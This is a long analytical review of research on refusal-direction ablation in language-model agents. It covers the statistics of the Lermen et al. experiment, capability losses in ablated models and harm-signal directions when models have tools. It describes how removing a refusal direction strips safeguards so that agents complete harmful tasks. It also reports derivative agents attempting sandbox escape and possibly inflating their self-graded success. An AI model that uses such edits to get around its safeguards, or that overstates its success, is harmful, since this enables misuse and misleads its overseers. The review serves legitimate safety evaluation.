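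Completed harmful tasks rose by 8 in each model, more than the lost refusals can explain. The 70B agent must have completed at least one task that it had previously failed without refusing, and the 8B agent at least five. Ablation adds no skill, so these gains need another explanation. Some of the earlier failures may have been refusals that didn't show in the final output, for example if the agent objected halfway through and then gave a poor answer. An ablated model may also be more likely to report success on tasks that it grades itself. The gains may also be partly luck, since each model has only one recorded outcome per task.

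Both models completed fewer benign tasks after ablation, which is some evidence against a general improvement. The benign results are weaker evidence against inflated self-reports. In an earlier version of the benchmark, most benign tasks had a known correct answer, while the agent graded itself mainly on more abstract tasks. Inflated self-reports could therefore have raised the harmful score without changing the benign score.

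### How much 28 tasks can show

The rise from 18 to 26 completed tasks is probably not chance alone. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if ablation had no effect. There were 56 runs on harmful tasks for each model, and 12 of them failed, 10 before ablation and 2 after. If ablation made no difference, those 12 failures would be spread at random over the two groups of 28. With C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 is

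p = 2 × [C(28,10)·C(28,2) + C(28,11)·C(28,1) + C(28,12)·C(28,0)] / C(56,12) ≈ 0.020

This treats the 56 runs as independent, but both versions of the model faced the same 28 tasks. A paired test (McNemar's) fits the design better. It sets aside the tasks on which both versions had the same outcome and asks whether the rest split evenly between improved and worsened. That normally requires the result of each task, and the appendix describes every task but gives only totals for the results. The totals still narrow it down to three cases, because the ablated agent failed only two tasks:

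- If the unmodified agent had failed both of those tasks too, 8 tasks improved and none got worse, and p ≈ 0.008.
- If it had failed one of them, 9 improved and 1 got worse, and p ≈ 0.021.
- If it had completed both, 10 improved and 2 got worse, and p ≈ 0.039.

The result is below the conventional threshold of 0.05 in every case, and both models have the same figures because their totals are equal.

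The 70B agent went from 7 refusals to none, so seven tasks changed in one direction and none in the other, which gives p = 2 × (1/2)⁷ ≈ 0.016. The 8B agent went from 3 refusals to none, which gives p = 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25. On its own, the 8B result is almost no evidence that ablation removes an agent's refusals, even though the 8B agent's completions rose as much as the 70B agent's.

All of these values are somewhat too favourable because the tasks overlap. Two involve blackmail, two require the agent to persuade someone to rent computing power, and two require it to frighten the same person with a false story about her holiday. The 28 tasks therefore provide less evidence than 28 independent tasks would. Even if they were independent, zero refusals in 28 would be compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 10%.

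Lermen and colleagues describe the drop in completed benign tasks as small and not significant. For the 8B model, completions fell from 22 to 19 of 24 tasks, which is indeed not significant (p ≈ 0.42). But a drop of 12.5 percentage points would matter if it were real, and 24 tasks are too few to tell.

### The conflicting accounts of the 8B model

The paper is inconsistent about how often the unmodified 8B agent refused. In a figure caption, Lermen and colleagues write that this model seems to have had more effective safety training, since it refused most of the harmful tasks. But in the text they report that it completed 18, which leaves at most 10 that it could have refused, and the appendix lists 3 refusals and 7 other failures. The text and appendix are consistent with each other, so the caption is almost certainly wrong.

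The caption may be left over from the earlier experiment. Lermen (2024), in *Creating unrestricted AI Agents with a refusal-vector ablated Llama 3 70B*, tested the previous generation of models on 15 harmful and 20 benign tasks. That forum post, now titled *Applying refusal-vector ablation to a Llama 3 70B agent*, describes the safety training of Llama 3 70B as very weak compared with that of Llama 3 8B. The caption would fit those models, but nothing in the paper confirms this origin.

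Later measurements also support the appendix. When Rodríguez and colleagues told the same two Llama 3.1 models to act on AgentHarm requests, the 8B refused 9.6% and the 70B refused 60.7%. The 8B figure is close to the 3 of 28 (10.7%) in the appendix. The 70B agent, however, refused only a quarter of Lermen and colleagues' tasks. The different tasks or the system prompt could explain this gap.

### The system prompt and the chat baseline

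For every agent and every chat request, Lermen and colleagues used a system prompt telling the model that it could do anything and that no rules bound it. The prompt alone can't explain the gap in refusals between chat and tool use, because the chat models refused everything despite it. But it may have had more effect once the models had tools, and the experiment included no run without it.

The unmodified Llama 3.1 completed its 18 tasks under instructions that encouraged it to ignore its limits. Lermen and colleagues conclude that the model will perform most harmful tasks "without modifications", which is true only in the sense that its weights were unchanged. The ablated agents worked under the same instructions, so their results reflect the combined effect of the edit and the prompt. In chat experiments by Arditi and colleagues, the system prompt could change an ablated Llama-2 model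 from mostly harmless to mostly harmful, so these agents might also have refused some tasks under a stricter prompt.

Of the 28 refusals in chat, 21 disappeared with the move to tools, but that number probably overestimates the safety that was lost. According to the abstract, the chat models refused to give advice on how to perform the tasks, whereas the agents were told to perform them. If the requests differed in that way, some of the gap may come from the wording. Models without tools also decline many requests because they can't carry them out, as Rodríguez and colleagues later found with benign requests. Lermen and colleagues didn't report how the chat models answered the benign tasks, so there's no way to subtract such refusals. The chat models also declined a supposedly harmful task that only asks for a website that sells sex toys and accepts cryptocurrency, which suggests that harm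 wasn't the reason for every refusal.

Lermen and colleagues also report no chat results for the ablated models, so we can't compare how well the edit worked with tools and in chat. A separate experiment by Wang and colleagues partly fills this gap for Llama 3.1 8B. Ablating a direction from the model cut its refusal rate in chat from 99% to 2%, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from 68.5 to 68.0. The evidence for the 70B model is less clear. Gupta and colleagues found only a small drop in chat refusals when they ablated it, but they used a direction that had failed the check for side effects.

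### Missing controls

Lermen and colleagues didn't ablate a random direction for comparison. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models decline to answer, included this control at increasing strength. The researchers found no clear systematic change in how often the model declined, so they could attribute their original effect to the particular direction.

Without this control, the Llama experiment can't rule out that some of the 7 refusals would have disappeared under any edit of similar size. Refusals in the tool setting do seem fragile. But random damage would probably make an agent worse at its tasks, and the ablated agents completed 8 more harmful tasks, so general disruption probably doesn't explain the whole result.

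Repeated runs would have been at least as useful. A model can refuse a task in one attempt and accept it in the next, and with 7 refusals, two or three reversals would change the result considerably. The live web adds more noise, since the ablated and unmodified agents may have found different pages. The two models also come from the same family and generation and had similar safety training, so testing both is closer to one test of the method than to two independent tests.

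### What carried over from chat

Despite these flaws, the experiment supports the fairly important conclusion that an edit derived from chat prompts can stop an agent from refusing harmful tasks, with no need to estimate a new direction from tool calls or retrain the model for agent work. Neither of the two edited agents refused any of the 28 harmful tasks, and both could still plan, call tools and finish tasks. For the 70B model, the drop in refusals is unlikely to be due to chance.

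This experiment doesn't show that the refusal direction controls an agent's planning, because the unmodified agents already planned and completed 18 harmful tasks. The results also don't show where in a task the direction mattered, because Lermen and colleagues looked only at final outputs. The 7 refusals could have come when the agent read the instruction, after an intermediate result or at the end. If they all came at the start, ablation may have affected only whether the agent began. Nearly all the harmful tasks state their purpose in the opening instruction, so the benchmark barely tests how agents respond to harm they discover partway through. To find out whether the direction influences the tool call itself, researchers have to intervene at the decision position, as some later experiments did.

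The results also cannot show whether chat and tool use share one refusal mechanism or only the ability to recognize harm, since the ablation may have removed part of that ability too.

Lermen and colleagues emphasise that training a chat model to refuse doesn't generalise well to agents, because the same model that declined all 28 requests in chat carried out most of them with tools. They mention the ablation result mainly as a warning that existing attacks also work on agents.

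One response to the paper takes a more hopeful view of the same numbers and sees ablation as a misused alignment technique. Ablation steers a model towards a chosen behaviour, and a similar edit might remove an unwanted one such as flattery. Refusal training lost much of its effect between chat and tool use, whereas the compliance produced by ablation extended from answering harmful requests to carrying them out. On this view, it would have been discouraging if the ablated model had answered harmful questions but still refused to act on them, because then steering a model's answers would not steer its actions.

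The two readings don't conflict, since one is about refusal training and the other about ablation, but the hopeful one has less evidence. Its author concedes that the failure of refusal training makes the success of ablation harder to judge. As the table shows, the unedited agents accepted 21 of the 28 tasks (25 for the 8B), so only the remaining 7 (3 for the 8B) can show whether compliance carried over. The argument also assumes that the ablated models complied in chat, which Lermen and colleagues didn't report.

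Removing refusals should also carry over to new settings more easily than training them. To refuse in a new setting, the model has to detect the harm there and convert that detection into a refusal, and a failure at either step prevents the refusal. Ablation only has to disable something those refusals need, and if it does, they disappear in every setting where they depended on it. Success at removing refusals is therefore weak evidence that the same kind of edit could make an agent reliably honest or careful, because that would require the desired behaviour to appear in untested situations.

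Lermen and colleagues propose a use for ablation that doesn't depend on which reading is right. Evaluators would run each benchmark twice, once with the original model to measure refusals and once with an ablated one to measure what the model could do if it didn't refuse. They criticise an earlier cybersecurity evaluation for testing only models that still had their safeguards. Their own results support the idea, since the unmodified 8B agent completed 18 harmful tasks and the ablated one completed 26. But if ablation also makes agents slightly less capable, as the benign scores may indicate, the second run would understate what the original model can do.

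### The dispute over publishing

The May 2024 post *Applying refusal-vector ablation to a Llama 3 70B agent* had already reported that ablated Llama 3 agents refused none of its harmful tasks, and that the unmodified models would write messages urging people not to vote or get vaccinated. In the comments, readers argued about whether the post should have been published. One objected that Lermen could have waited for someone else to do the work, because each such demonstration brings dangerous uses closer, even if only by days.

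Lermen replied that ablated models and agent software were already available on public sites, although he accepted that the post might bring them more attention. He also pointed out that Llama 3 70B performed many unethical tasks without any attempt to bypass its safeguards, so in those cases he was only connecting a model to tools. He hoped the demonstration would prepare people for such agents and perhaps make developers more careful about what they release. The critic agreed that the post itself added little risk and that the work might be useful, but still thought it better not to speed things up at all.

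The later numbers partly support Lermen. If tools alone make a model accept most harmful tasks, the report of an ablated agent helps a malicious user less than it seems to, and the unmodified model's weakness is the more important finding for developers. Still, ablation raised the number of completed tasks from 18 to 26.

Another commenter saw a conflict between understanding models and protecting them from misuse, because anyone who learns that refusal depends on one direction also learns what to remove. The commenter could think of only one technical remedy, which was to train models so that refusal no longer had such a simple form, but researchers would then lose one of their few insights into how models work. The alternative was to stop releasing the weights of models above some level of capability.

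Another reader asked whether ablation was necessary, since Meta also releases base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions or refuse them. Lermen answered that base models are hard to control and that Meta hadn't trained them to call functions. An ablated model keeps the training that makes it a usable agent, so the method matters more for tool use than it might for text alone.

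When a reader doubted that one of these agents could pursue a goal such as making money for hours without getting stuck, Lermen replied that he was "pretty sure" it couldn't. He said it was competent only at tasks like those in the post, and he edited the text to make that clear. He added that Llama 3 could hold only about 8,000 tokens of context, too few for a task that long.

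## What refusal-ablated models do in long security tasks, and what they lose

An agent may still fail at its task after it stops refusing. A completion rate alone doesn't distinguish an agent that refuses a task it could complete from one that tries and fails, so researchers have to measure willingness and ability separately.

In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) ablated the refusal direction in three sizes of the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder. They asked each model to add a given type of security flaw to safe code, to produce training material for programs that detect such flaws. Before ablation, the 14B model refused every request, the 7B refused 73% of requests from one dataset and 5% from another, and the 3B hardly ever refused. Ablation brought refusals to zero or close to it at every size. The 14B model then succeeded 88–97% of the time and the 7B 89–90%, but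 the 3B only 25–48%. Testing only the unmodified 14B model would therefore have missed its ability to do the task. The 3B model had hardly ever refused even before ablation, so its failures mostly reflected a lack of skill.

The opposite mistake is to treat a model's incompetence as safety. *INSEP* (2026), a paper on defending models against ablation, warns that harm classifiers count gibberish and off-topic replies as safe, so a broken model can appear well-behaved.

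Carleo and colleagues' requests each needed only one answer. An agent has to work through many steps, so a lack of skill has more chances to show.

### Official models and their reduced-refusal derivatives

In the preprint *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, David and Gervais (2026) compared four official models with derivatives that other people had modified to refuse less. Each agent worked in a sandbox (an isolated environment) on small pieces of code with known flaws, reading files and running commands until it submitted a report or used up its budget. All the work was authorised and defensive, so a refusal would have been a mistake.

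The 30 tasks are split evenly among five kinds: locating a flaw, checking whether the flawed code can be reached, showing that the flaw can be triggered, confirming that a patch blocks it, and writing a report on it. Each model attempted every task with five random seeds, for 150 runs per model. Within a pair, David and Gervais kept the task, seed, tools, budget and surrounding software the same. They used fixed rules to judge whether each run succeeded and to give it a grounding score from 0 to 5, with one point each for reading the right file and for naming the file, the function or other symbol, the type of flaw and the supporting evidence. The score comes from text matching, so it shows whether a report refers to the right code but not whether its reasoning is sound.

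Only two of the four pairs clearly test ablation. David and Gervais describe the Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and Llama 3.1 8B derivatives as "abliterated". They call the two Gemma 4 derivatives "uncensored" and don't say whether their maker used ablation, further training or both.

| Pair | Derivative | Official: completed | Derivative: completed | Difference (points) | p-value | Grounding, official / derivative |
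|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Uncensored, method not stated | 1 of 150 | 21 of 150 | +13.3 | 0.00001 | 3.27 / 3.91 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Uncensored, method not stated | 0 of 150 | 16 of 150 | +10.7 | 0.00003 | 1.64 / 4.12 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Ablated | 8 of 150 | 3 of 150 | −3.3 | 0.18 | 3.17 / 3.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ablated | 5 of 150 | 0 of 150 | −3.3 | 0.06 | 2.80 / 0.21 |

The p-values come from McNemar's test on runs matched by task and seed. David and Gervais report no p-value for Llama, but five changes in one direction and none in the other give p = 2 × (1/2)⁵ ≈ 0.06. Both ablated models did slightly worse than their official versions, by margins that could be chance.

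The Gemma gains are large, but less certain than their p-values suggest. If all 150 pairs of runs were independent, the 95% intervals would be roughly 8 to 19 points for the 31B model and 6 to 16 for the 26B. But the five runs on each task tend to end the same way. David and Gervais also ran a test that treats each task as one unit and randomly flips the sign of its difference, which gave p-values of 0.024 for the 31B model and 0.032 for the 26B. Since the official 26B model completed nothing, every difference favours the derivative, and if k tasks differ, p = 2 × (1/2)ᵏ. The reported 0.032 fits k = 6, so the derivative's 16 successes probably came from only six of the 30 tasks. No model in the study completed any task that required it to trigger a flaw or verify a patch.

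### Why refusal doesn't explain the Gemma results

Neither version of either Gemma model refused in any of the security runs, so fewer refusals can't explain the gains. Telling the official 31B model that the work was authorised didn't help (0 of 150 completed), and neither did a jailbreak prompt (1 of 150). The paper reports no refusal rates for the Qwen and Llama pairs, so for the derivatives that do test ablation, we can't tell whether there were any refusals to remove.

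David and Gervais also gave every model 20 ordinary coding tasks, again with five seeds. They would attribute a gain to reduced safety training only if the derivative had no similar lead on ordinary code. The Gemma pairs failed this check. The 31B derivative completed 39 of 100 coding runs and the 26B derivative 41, while the official models completed none. The gap was larger on these harmless tasks than on the security tasks, so the security content can't explain why the official models did worse.

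The official models' score of zero on 100 simple coding runs is suspicious. Google presents Gemma 4 as suited to coding and agent work, and in Rodríguez and colleagues' experiment the official 31B model usually finished the harmful tasks it attempted. The official models in this study were probably poorly matched to the software around them. In a first version of that software, the official 31B model failed to use the tools properly in 50 of 50 runs, compared with 1 of 50 for its derivative. David and Gervais then switched to a more forgiving version, which listed the files in advance and corrected the most common errors. The tool failures disappeared, but the official model still completed 0 of 50 runs, while the derivative went from 5 to 10. The remaining difference was in the models' reports. In one run, the official model read the right file but named the wrong function.

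Differences in how the models were packaged could produce a gap like this. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, found that an ablated version of Gemma 4 26B came with an outdated prompt template that garbled the system prompt, so Fafuła discarded those runs and repeated them with the official template. An earlier pilot had compared two versions compressed by different methods, and its main finding did not hold in a cleaner comparison. David and Gervais also used compressed files, and in at least the 26B and Qwen pairs, the official model and the derivative came from different publishers. They matched the compression level where they could, but call the derivatives imperfect comparisons.

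The Llama result may have a similar cause. The ablated model failed at using the tools in 124 of 150 runs, compared with 35 for the official model, and its grounding was close to zero on the ordinary coding tasks as well. Ablation doesn't always do this to Llama 3.1 8B, since the version that Lermen and colleagues ablated could still call tools and finish most tasks. Their software and tasks were different, but a fault in this particular model file seems more likely than a general effect of ablation.

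Qwen is the cleanest test of ablation in the study, and ablation made little difference to it. Grounding was nearly identical in the original and ablated versions, and both read the expected files in every run. Carleo and colleagues ablated the same base model at 7B, and it could insert a flaw into a single piece of code about nine times in ten. In this study, the ablated version completed only 2% of the longer tasks, so these agents were limited mainly by skill.

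David and Gervais also counted unsafe actions, such as trying to leave the sandbox, contacting outside systems or writing reusable attack instructions. The 26B Gemma derivative took such actions in 5.3% of runs, while the official 26B model took none. The Llama derivative did so in 3.3% of runs. The models in the 31B and Qwen pairs took no unsafe actions. The 26B derivative's figure represents only eight runs, and the official 26B model made so little progress that it had fewer chances to act unsafely.

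### What ablation costs on harmless work

Ablation causes almost no loss on most short tests. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026), ablating the refusal direction changed MMLU accuracy by at most 2.1 percentage points in six models of 8B to 32B parameters. Ablating a random direction had similarly small effects. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) reports changes of at most one point on MMLU and on tests of common sense and instruction-following, but a fall of 7.1 points on TruthfulQA. All 13 of Arditi and colleagues' models also scored lower on TruthfulQA after ablation.

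In the six-model test, each answer was a single letter and the model could write at most four tokens, so damage that builds up over a long text wouldn't show.

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) ablated four open-weight reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The models were Qwen3 8B, gpt-oss 20B and two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its output). They tested each model before and after ablation on AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and BBEH Mini (difficult reasoning problems). Performance fell in ten of the twelve comparisons, typically by 5–30% in relative terms, so a score of 60% would drop to between 57% and 42%.

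Some of these drops may be noise, since AIME 2025 has only 30 problems and the capability tests had no random-direction control, but noise alone can't easily explain ten drops out of twelve. The choice of direction may also have contributed. Yamaguchi and colleagues picked the layer where ablation produced the most harmful compliance while the model still wrote complete, coherent answers. They did not use Arditi and colleagues' KL check on harmless prompts, and a direction chosen without it could do more damage.

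Ablated models also reached their token limit more often before finishing their chain of thought. In gpt-oss 20B, the share of unfinished chains of thought rose from 2.4% to 4.1% with a direction estimated from the chain of thought, and to 39.9% with one estimated from the end of the prompt. Some of these outputs had turned into endless loops or gibberish. Unfinished outputs would be a serious problem for an agent, which needs a complete, well-formed tool call at every step. These outputs came from harmful prompts, so the rate on harmless work could be lower.

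There is little evidence on whether ablation makes agents less capable. The ablated Llama 3.1 agents completed slightly fewer benign tasks than the originals, but the drop could be due to chance. The security study also provides little evidence, because the official Qwen and Llama models completed so few tasks that their derivatives could hardly do worse.

Ablation can also change a model's decisions when there is nothing to refuse. Fafuła gave official and ablated versions of Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B the same written evidence about 60 Warsaw-listed companies over 18 weeks and asked whether each share would rise or fall in the coming week. No version refused, and every answer was correctly formatted. The ablated Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the official one (95% interval 8.5 to 16.0), and the ablated Qwen 7.4 points more often (5.0 to 9.7). None of the versions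 had any skill at forecasting. Stated confidence fell very slightly in Gemma and rose in Qwen, so ablation didn't simply make both models bolder.

This is a draft by a single researcher, and it has no random-direction control, so it can't show that the refusal direction in particular causes the optimism. But the result matters for agents, because an agent constantly judges whether a source is good enough or a step has worked. An ablated agent that leans towards "yes" might complete more tasks, or declare success too early. A similar shift could have inflated the self-graded results in the Llama 3.1 experiment.

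### How small losses could add up over many steps

Suppose that every step of a task succeeds with probability p, that the steps are independent, and that one failure ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ. The following numbers are invented for illustration and don't come from any experiment:

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

A drop of three percentage points in the per-step success rate might look minor in a short test, but it would nearly halve the completion rate over 20 steps.

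Real agents may not follow this formula, because they can notice an error and try again. If the agent repairs 80% of its failed steps (also an invented figure), the success rate per step becomes p + (1 − p) × 0.8, which is 0.996 for the first agent and 0.99 for the second. Over 20 steps they would complete about 92% and 82% of tasks, so the gap shrinks from 31 points to 10. Many mistakes also matter little, since an agent that opens the wrong file can usually open another.

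However, ablation might weaken an agent's ability to recover from failed steps. If the second agent repaired only half of its failed steps, its completion rate would fall to about 60%. Nobody seems to have measured how often ablated agents fail at each step or how often they recover, so it's unclear which of these cases is most realistic.

### Using ablation to find out what a model could do

Lermen and colleagues propose testing each model both with and without ablation. The 14B coding model best supports this proposal, since ablation raised its score from zero to about 90%. The method also requires few resources and matches what a malicious user could easily do.

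Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI removed refusals from gpt-oss 120B with a more expensive method. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its score on GPQA. To simulate an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, they then trained it further on biology with a web browser and on cybersecurity in a terminal.

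On one set of long-form biology questions, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the trained version exceeded the human expert baseline. Testing only the released model would have been badly misleading. In cybersecurity, the released model never refused any of the tests, so refusals weren't hiding any ability. Extra training improved its results on the hardest hacking puzzles only slightly, within the margin of error. In simulated networks that required a sequence of steps, every version scored zero unless it received hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses in agent work, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches too early.

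An ablated copy can understate a model's abilities because some refusals may survive and because the edit can damage the skills under test, particularly in long tasks. In the criminal-law study, ablation raised the success rate on a set of harmful requests only from 14.5% to 55.5%, and it isn't clear how many of the remaining failures were refusals and how many were due to inability. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that ablation removed refusals less reliably from reasoning models than from ordinary chat models. For the gpt-oss family, reinforcement learning may well be a safer choice than ablation, given how many outputs the ablated 20B model left unfinished, though the two studies used models of different sizes.

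Testing an ablated model also doesn't show how much an attacker could add with tools and further training. The biology gains came partly from the browser and the extra training, so testing an ablated copy without them would have missed that part. But a specially trained model can exaggerate the risk from an ordinary user, who has neither the data nor the money to train one. To separate the two risks, Wallace and colleagues also reported results for a version trained only to stop refusing.

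They list three limitations of their own method: small training sets, simple tools, and the possibility that an attacker could restore knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Few outside evaluators have the resources to repeat the work, so ablation may be the only practical option for many of them.

*INSEP* scores each defence against the strongest edit that leaves the model coherent. Evaluators who use ablation to test capabilities could similarly reduce errors by trying several edits and keeping the best result. They would also need to run the original and ablated models on harmless tasks of similar length and difficulty. If the ablated model does worse on those, its score on the dangerous tasks is probably too low. If it does much better, as the Gemma derivatives did, something other than refusal has changed, and the comparison gives little evidence of how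 much refusals lowered the original model's score.

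## Whether the model still recognises harm when it has tools

When a model refuses less with tools, it may no longer register that the request is harmful, or it may register the harm and make the call anyway. The two explanations are easiest to compare in a simple model. Suppose the activations give each request a harm reading h, and the model refuses when the reading is above a threshold θ:

refuse if h > θ

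In an example with invented numbers, a request might have a reading of 4 in chat, where the threshold for refusal is 1, so the model refuses. With tools, the model would stop refusing if the reading fell to 0.5 and the threshold stayed at 1, or if the reading stayed at 4 and the threshold rose to 6. The tool call would look the same in both cases, so researchers have to measure the reading as well as the response.

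### What agents know about risk and what they do

One way to test whether a model recognises harm is to ask it. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 328 runs in which an agent with simulated tools did something risky, such as deleting files without checking whether they mattered. They then tested nine models, all now several generations old. The models classified the action as risky more than 98% of the time when given a short summary of the situation and the action, and 60–88% of the time when given the full record of the run. But when the models were placed in the same run just before the risky step, they continued safely in only 5–26% of cases.

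The design of these tests exaggerates the gap between the model's ability to recognise risk and its ability to avoid it. Every case in the two question-and-answer tests was risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would have passed. The runs also came from agents that had already gone wrong, which makes low scores in the acting test more likely. Most importantly, a question about risk draws attention to the risk, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model had recognised the danger when it acted without being asked about it.

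The models could still recognise much of the harm when asked. Tang and colleagues had a second copy of each model check the agent's proposed actions, working from an abstract summary of the run, and the share of safe continuations rose to 45–80%. But these were mostly ordinary tasks that agents carried out carelessly, and a model may handle openly harmful requests differently.

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) also concludes that agents' failures don't mainly come from a poor understanding of the rules, because the agents wrote compliant text while taking actions that broke the rules. Nawal and colleagues found written refusals alongside a third of harmful calls, which also fits this explanation. The other two-thirds came without a written refusal. The model may or may not have registered the harm in those calls, and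 its activations can provide evidence of whether it did.

### Separating harm from refusal in chat

Harm and refusal are hard to separate in activations because chat models usually refuse what is harmful and accept what isn't. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated them in three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters by comparing the last token of the user's instruction with the decision position. A few formatting markers between these positions end the user's turn and open the model's. When the researchers left these markers out, refusals of harmful instructions fell from 96% to 59% in Llama 3 8B, by about 15 points in Llama 2 7B, and by about 17 points in Qwen2 7B.

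The informative cases are the model's mistakes, meaning harmful instructions that it accepted and harmless ones that it refused. For each activation h, Zhao and colleagues calculated whether it was closer to the average for refused harmful instructions or to the average for accepted harmless ones:

s = cos(h, μ_refused harmful) − cos(h, μ_accepted harmless)

At the end of the instruction, s was mostly positive for harmful instructions that the model accepted and mostly negative for harmless ones that it refused, so the activations there grouped by whether the instruction was harmful. At the decision position the pattern reversed, and the activations grouped by whether the model was about to refuse.

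To test this causally, the researchers asked the model whether each instruction could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. "No", normally a refusal, now meant that the instruction was harmless. Adding the harm direction, estimated at the end of the instruction, switched the answer for harmless instructions from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction, estimated at the decision position, generally left it at "No". For harmful instructions, subtracting the harm direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

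If the two directions carried the same information, steering along them should have had the same effect. The experiment is better evidence about the harm direction than about the refusal direction, because steering along the harm direction clearly changed the model's answer about harm. Steering towards refusal may just make the word "No" more likely, which could hide a change of judgement. The researchers also steered different tokens in the two interventions, because refusal steering had little effect when they applied it to the instruction alone.

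In a further test, closer to an agent's situation, Zhao and colleagues trained the models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful instructions. The models began to accept new harmful instructions, but the harm score measured at the end of the instruction barely changed. So a model can stop refusing while a measurable harm signal remains. The researchers call their result an existence proof, and none of their models had tools.

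### Harm readings with and without tools

Rodríguez and colleagues looked for the same signal in their eight models. They estimated one harm direction from chat prompts and another from tool prompts, both at the decision position, and used each to sort harmful requests from benign ones. They tested each direction only on requests they had not used to estimate it.

They measured the sorting with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request has a higher reading than a randomly chosen benign one. A score of 1 means perfect sorting, and 0.5 means chance. Suppose three harmful requests have readings of 5, 4 and 2, and three benign ones have readings of 3, 1 and 0. The harmful request has the higher reading in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

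The table gives the AUROC for three combinations of direction and prompt. Its last two columns give the cosine similarity between the chat and tool directions, and between two estimates of the same direction made from separate halves of the requests.

| Model | Chat direction on chat prompts | Chat direction on tool prompts | Tool direction on tool prompts | Cosine, chat and tool | Cosine, repeated estimate |
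|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.943 | 0.896 | 0.868 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.944 | 0.913 | 0.921 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.947 | 0.809 | 0.892 | 0.22 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.937 | 0.894 | 0.887 | 0.26 | 0.98 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.930 | 0.867 | 0.820 | 0.47 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.911 | 0.825 | 0.890 | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.917 | 0.879 | 0.892 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
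| gpt-oss 20B | 0.811 | 0.758 | 0.735 | 0.71 | 0.94 |

A direction learned only from chat prompts still separates harmful from harmless tool prompts, with scores of 0.758–0.913, well above chance. In four models it separates them slightly better than the direction learned from tool prompts. Directions learned from tool prompts score 0.732–0.941 on chat prompts.

Sorting with the chat direction gets somewhat worse in every model, but the size of the loss barely predicts how much refusal drops. Qwen3 32B has the smallest loss (0.03) but the second-largest drop in refusals, while Gemma 4 12B has the second-largest loss (0.09) but the smallest drop. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between the loss and the relative drop in refusals is about −0.05. Eight models are too few to rule out a connection, but if a fading harm signal were the main cause of the drop in refusals, some relationship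 would probably be visible.

In chat, gpt-oss refused about 61% of the benign requests and cited harm in most of those refusals. It therefore seems to classify as harmful many requests that the benchmark labels benign, which may explain its low score.

The result is more extreme in the privacy scenarios. With tools, Qwen3 8B refused none of the requests to disclose private information, yet its harm direction separated them from benign requests with an AUROC of 1.000. Llama 3.1 8B refused 0.4% of them, and its AUROC was 0.977. However, the benign requests in this set explicitly specify a message without private information, so the wording alone could account for the separation.

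### Similar information along different directions

The chat and tool directions differ, although they sort nearly equally well. Their cosine similarity is 0.22 to 0.71, against 0.94 to 0.99 for repeated estimates within one setting, so estimation error can't explain the difference. The two directions are still related, since even 0.22 is far above the cosine of about 1/√4096 ≈ 0.016 that two random directions typically have in 4,096 dimensions, the size of Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream.

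The link between the cosine and the sorting is simple. Write δ for the difference between the average activations on harmful and benign tool prompts. The gap between those averages along the chat direction is

δ · r̂_chat = ‖δ‖ × cos(r̂_tool, r̂_chat)

In Llama 3.1 8B, the chat direction captures only about 22% of the full gap. That direction can still sort most requests correctly if individual prompts also vary little along it. Ablating it would leave most of the gap, which is one reason to test how much a chat-derived edit affects the model when it has tools.

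The directions for the different settings tend to separate in the later layers. In most models, their cosine similarity, corrected for estimation error, falls with depth. It partly recovers in the two Qwen models and stays between 0.71 and 0.81 in gpt-oss. Estimates from early layers were too noisy to show whether the directions had already diverged there.

Rodríguez and colleagues estimated a refusal direction from the prompts with visible tools and from those that asked for action, and compared the average readings with those in chat. Making the tools visible accounted for most of the change from chat to action, although those prompts still asked for prose rather than action.

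### Testing the neurons behind the reading

Different directions could still come from the same internal computation. To test this, Rodríguez and colleagues turned to individual neurons in four consecutive late MLP layers. A neuron with activation a adds a multiple of a fixed vector o to the residual stream, so its contribution along a harm direction is

s = a × (o · r̂)

Each neuron's score is its average contribution along a harm direction on harmful requests minus its average on benign ones. The scores were calculated separately for chat and tools, using a single direction estimated from both. The vector o and the direction are the same in both settings, so any difference comes from when the neuron is active. Within a setting, the scores were very stable, with rank correlations of 0.96–0.98 between separate halves of the requests in the seven dense models (those that use all their parameters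 for every token). Between chat and tools, the correlation was only 0.11–0.45.

They then selected two groups of neurons, those that contributed more with tools than in chat and those that contributed more in chat. They disabled each group by fixing its activations at their average on benign requests, and measured how far the harm reading fell on new harmful requests. For comparison, they also disabled the group selected for the other setting, and a random group matched for layer and size of contribution.

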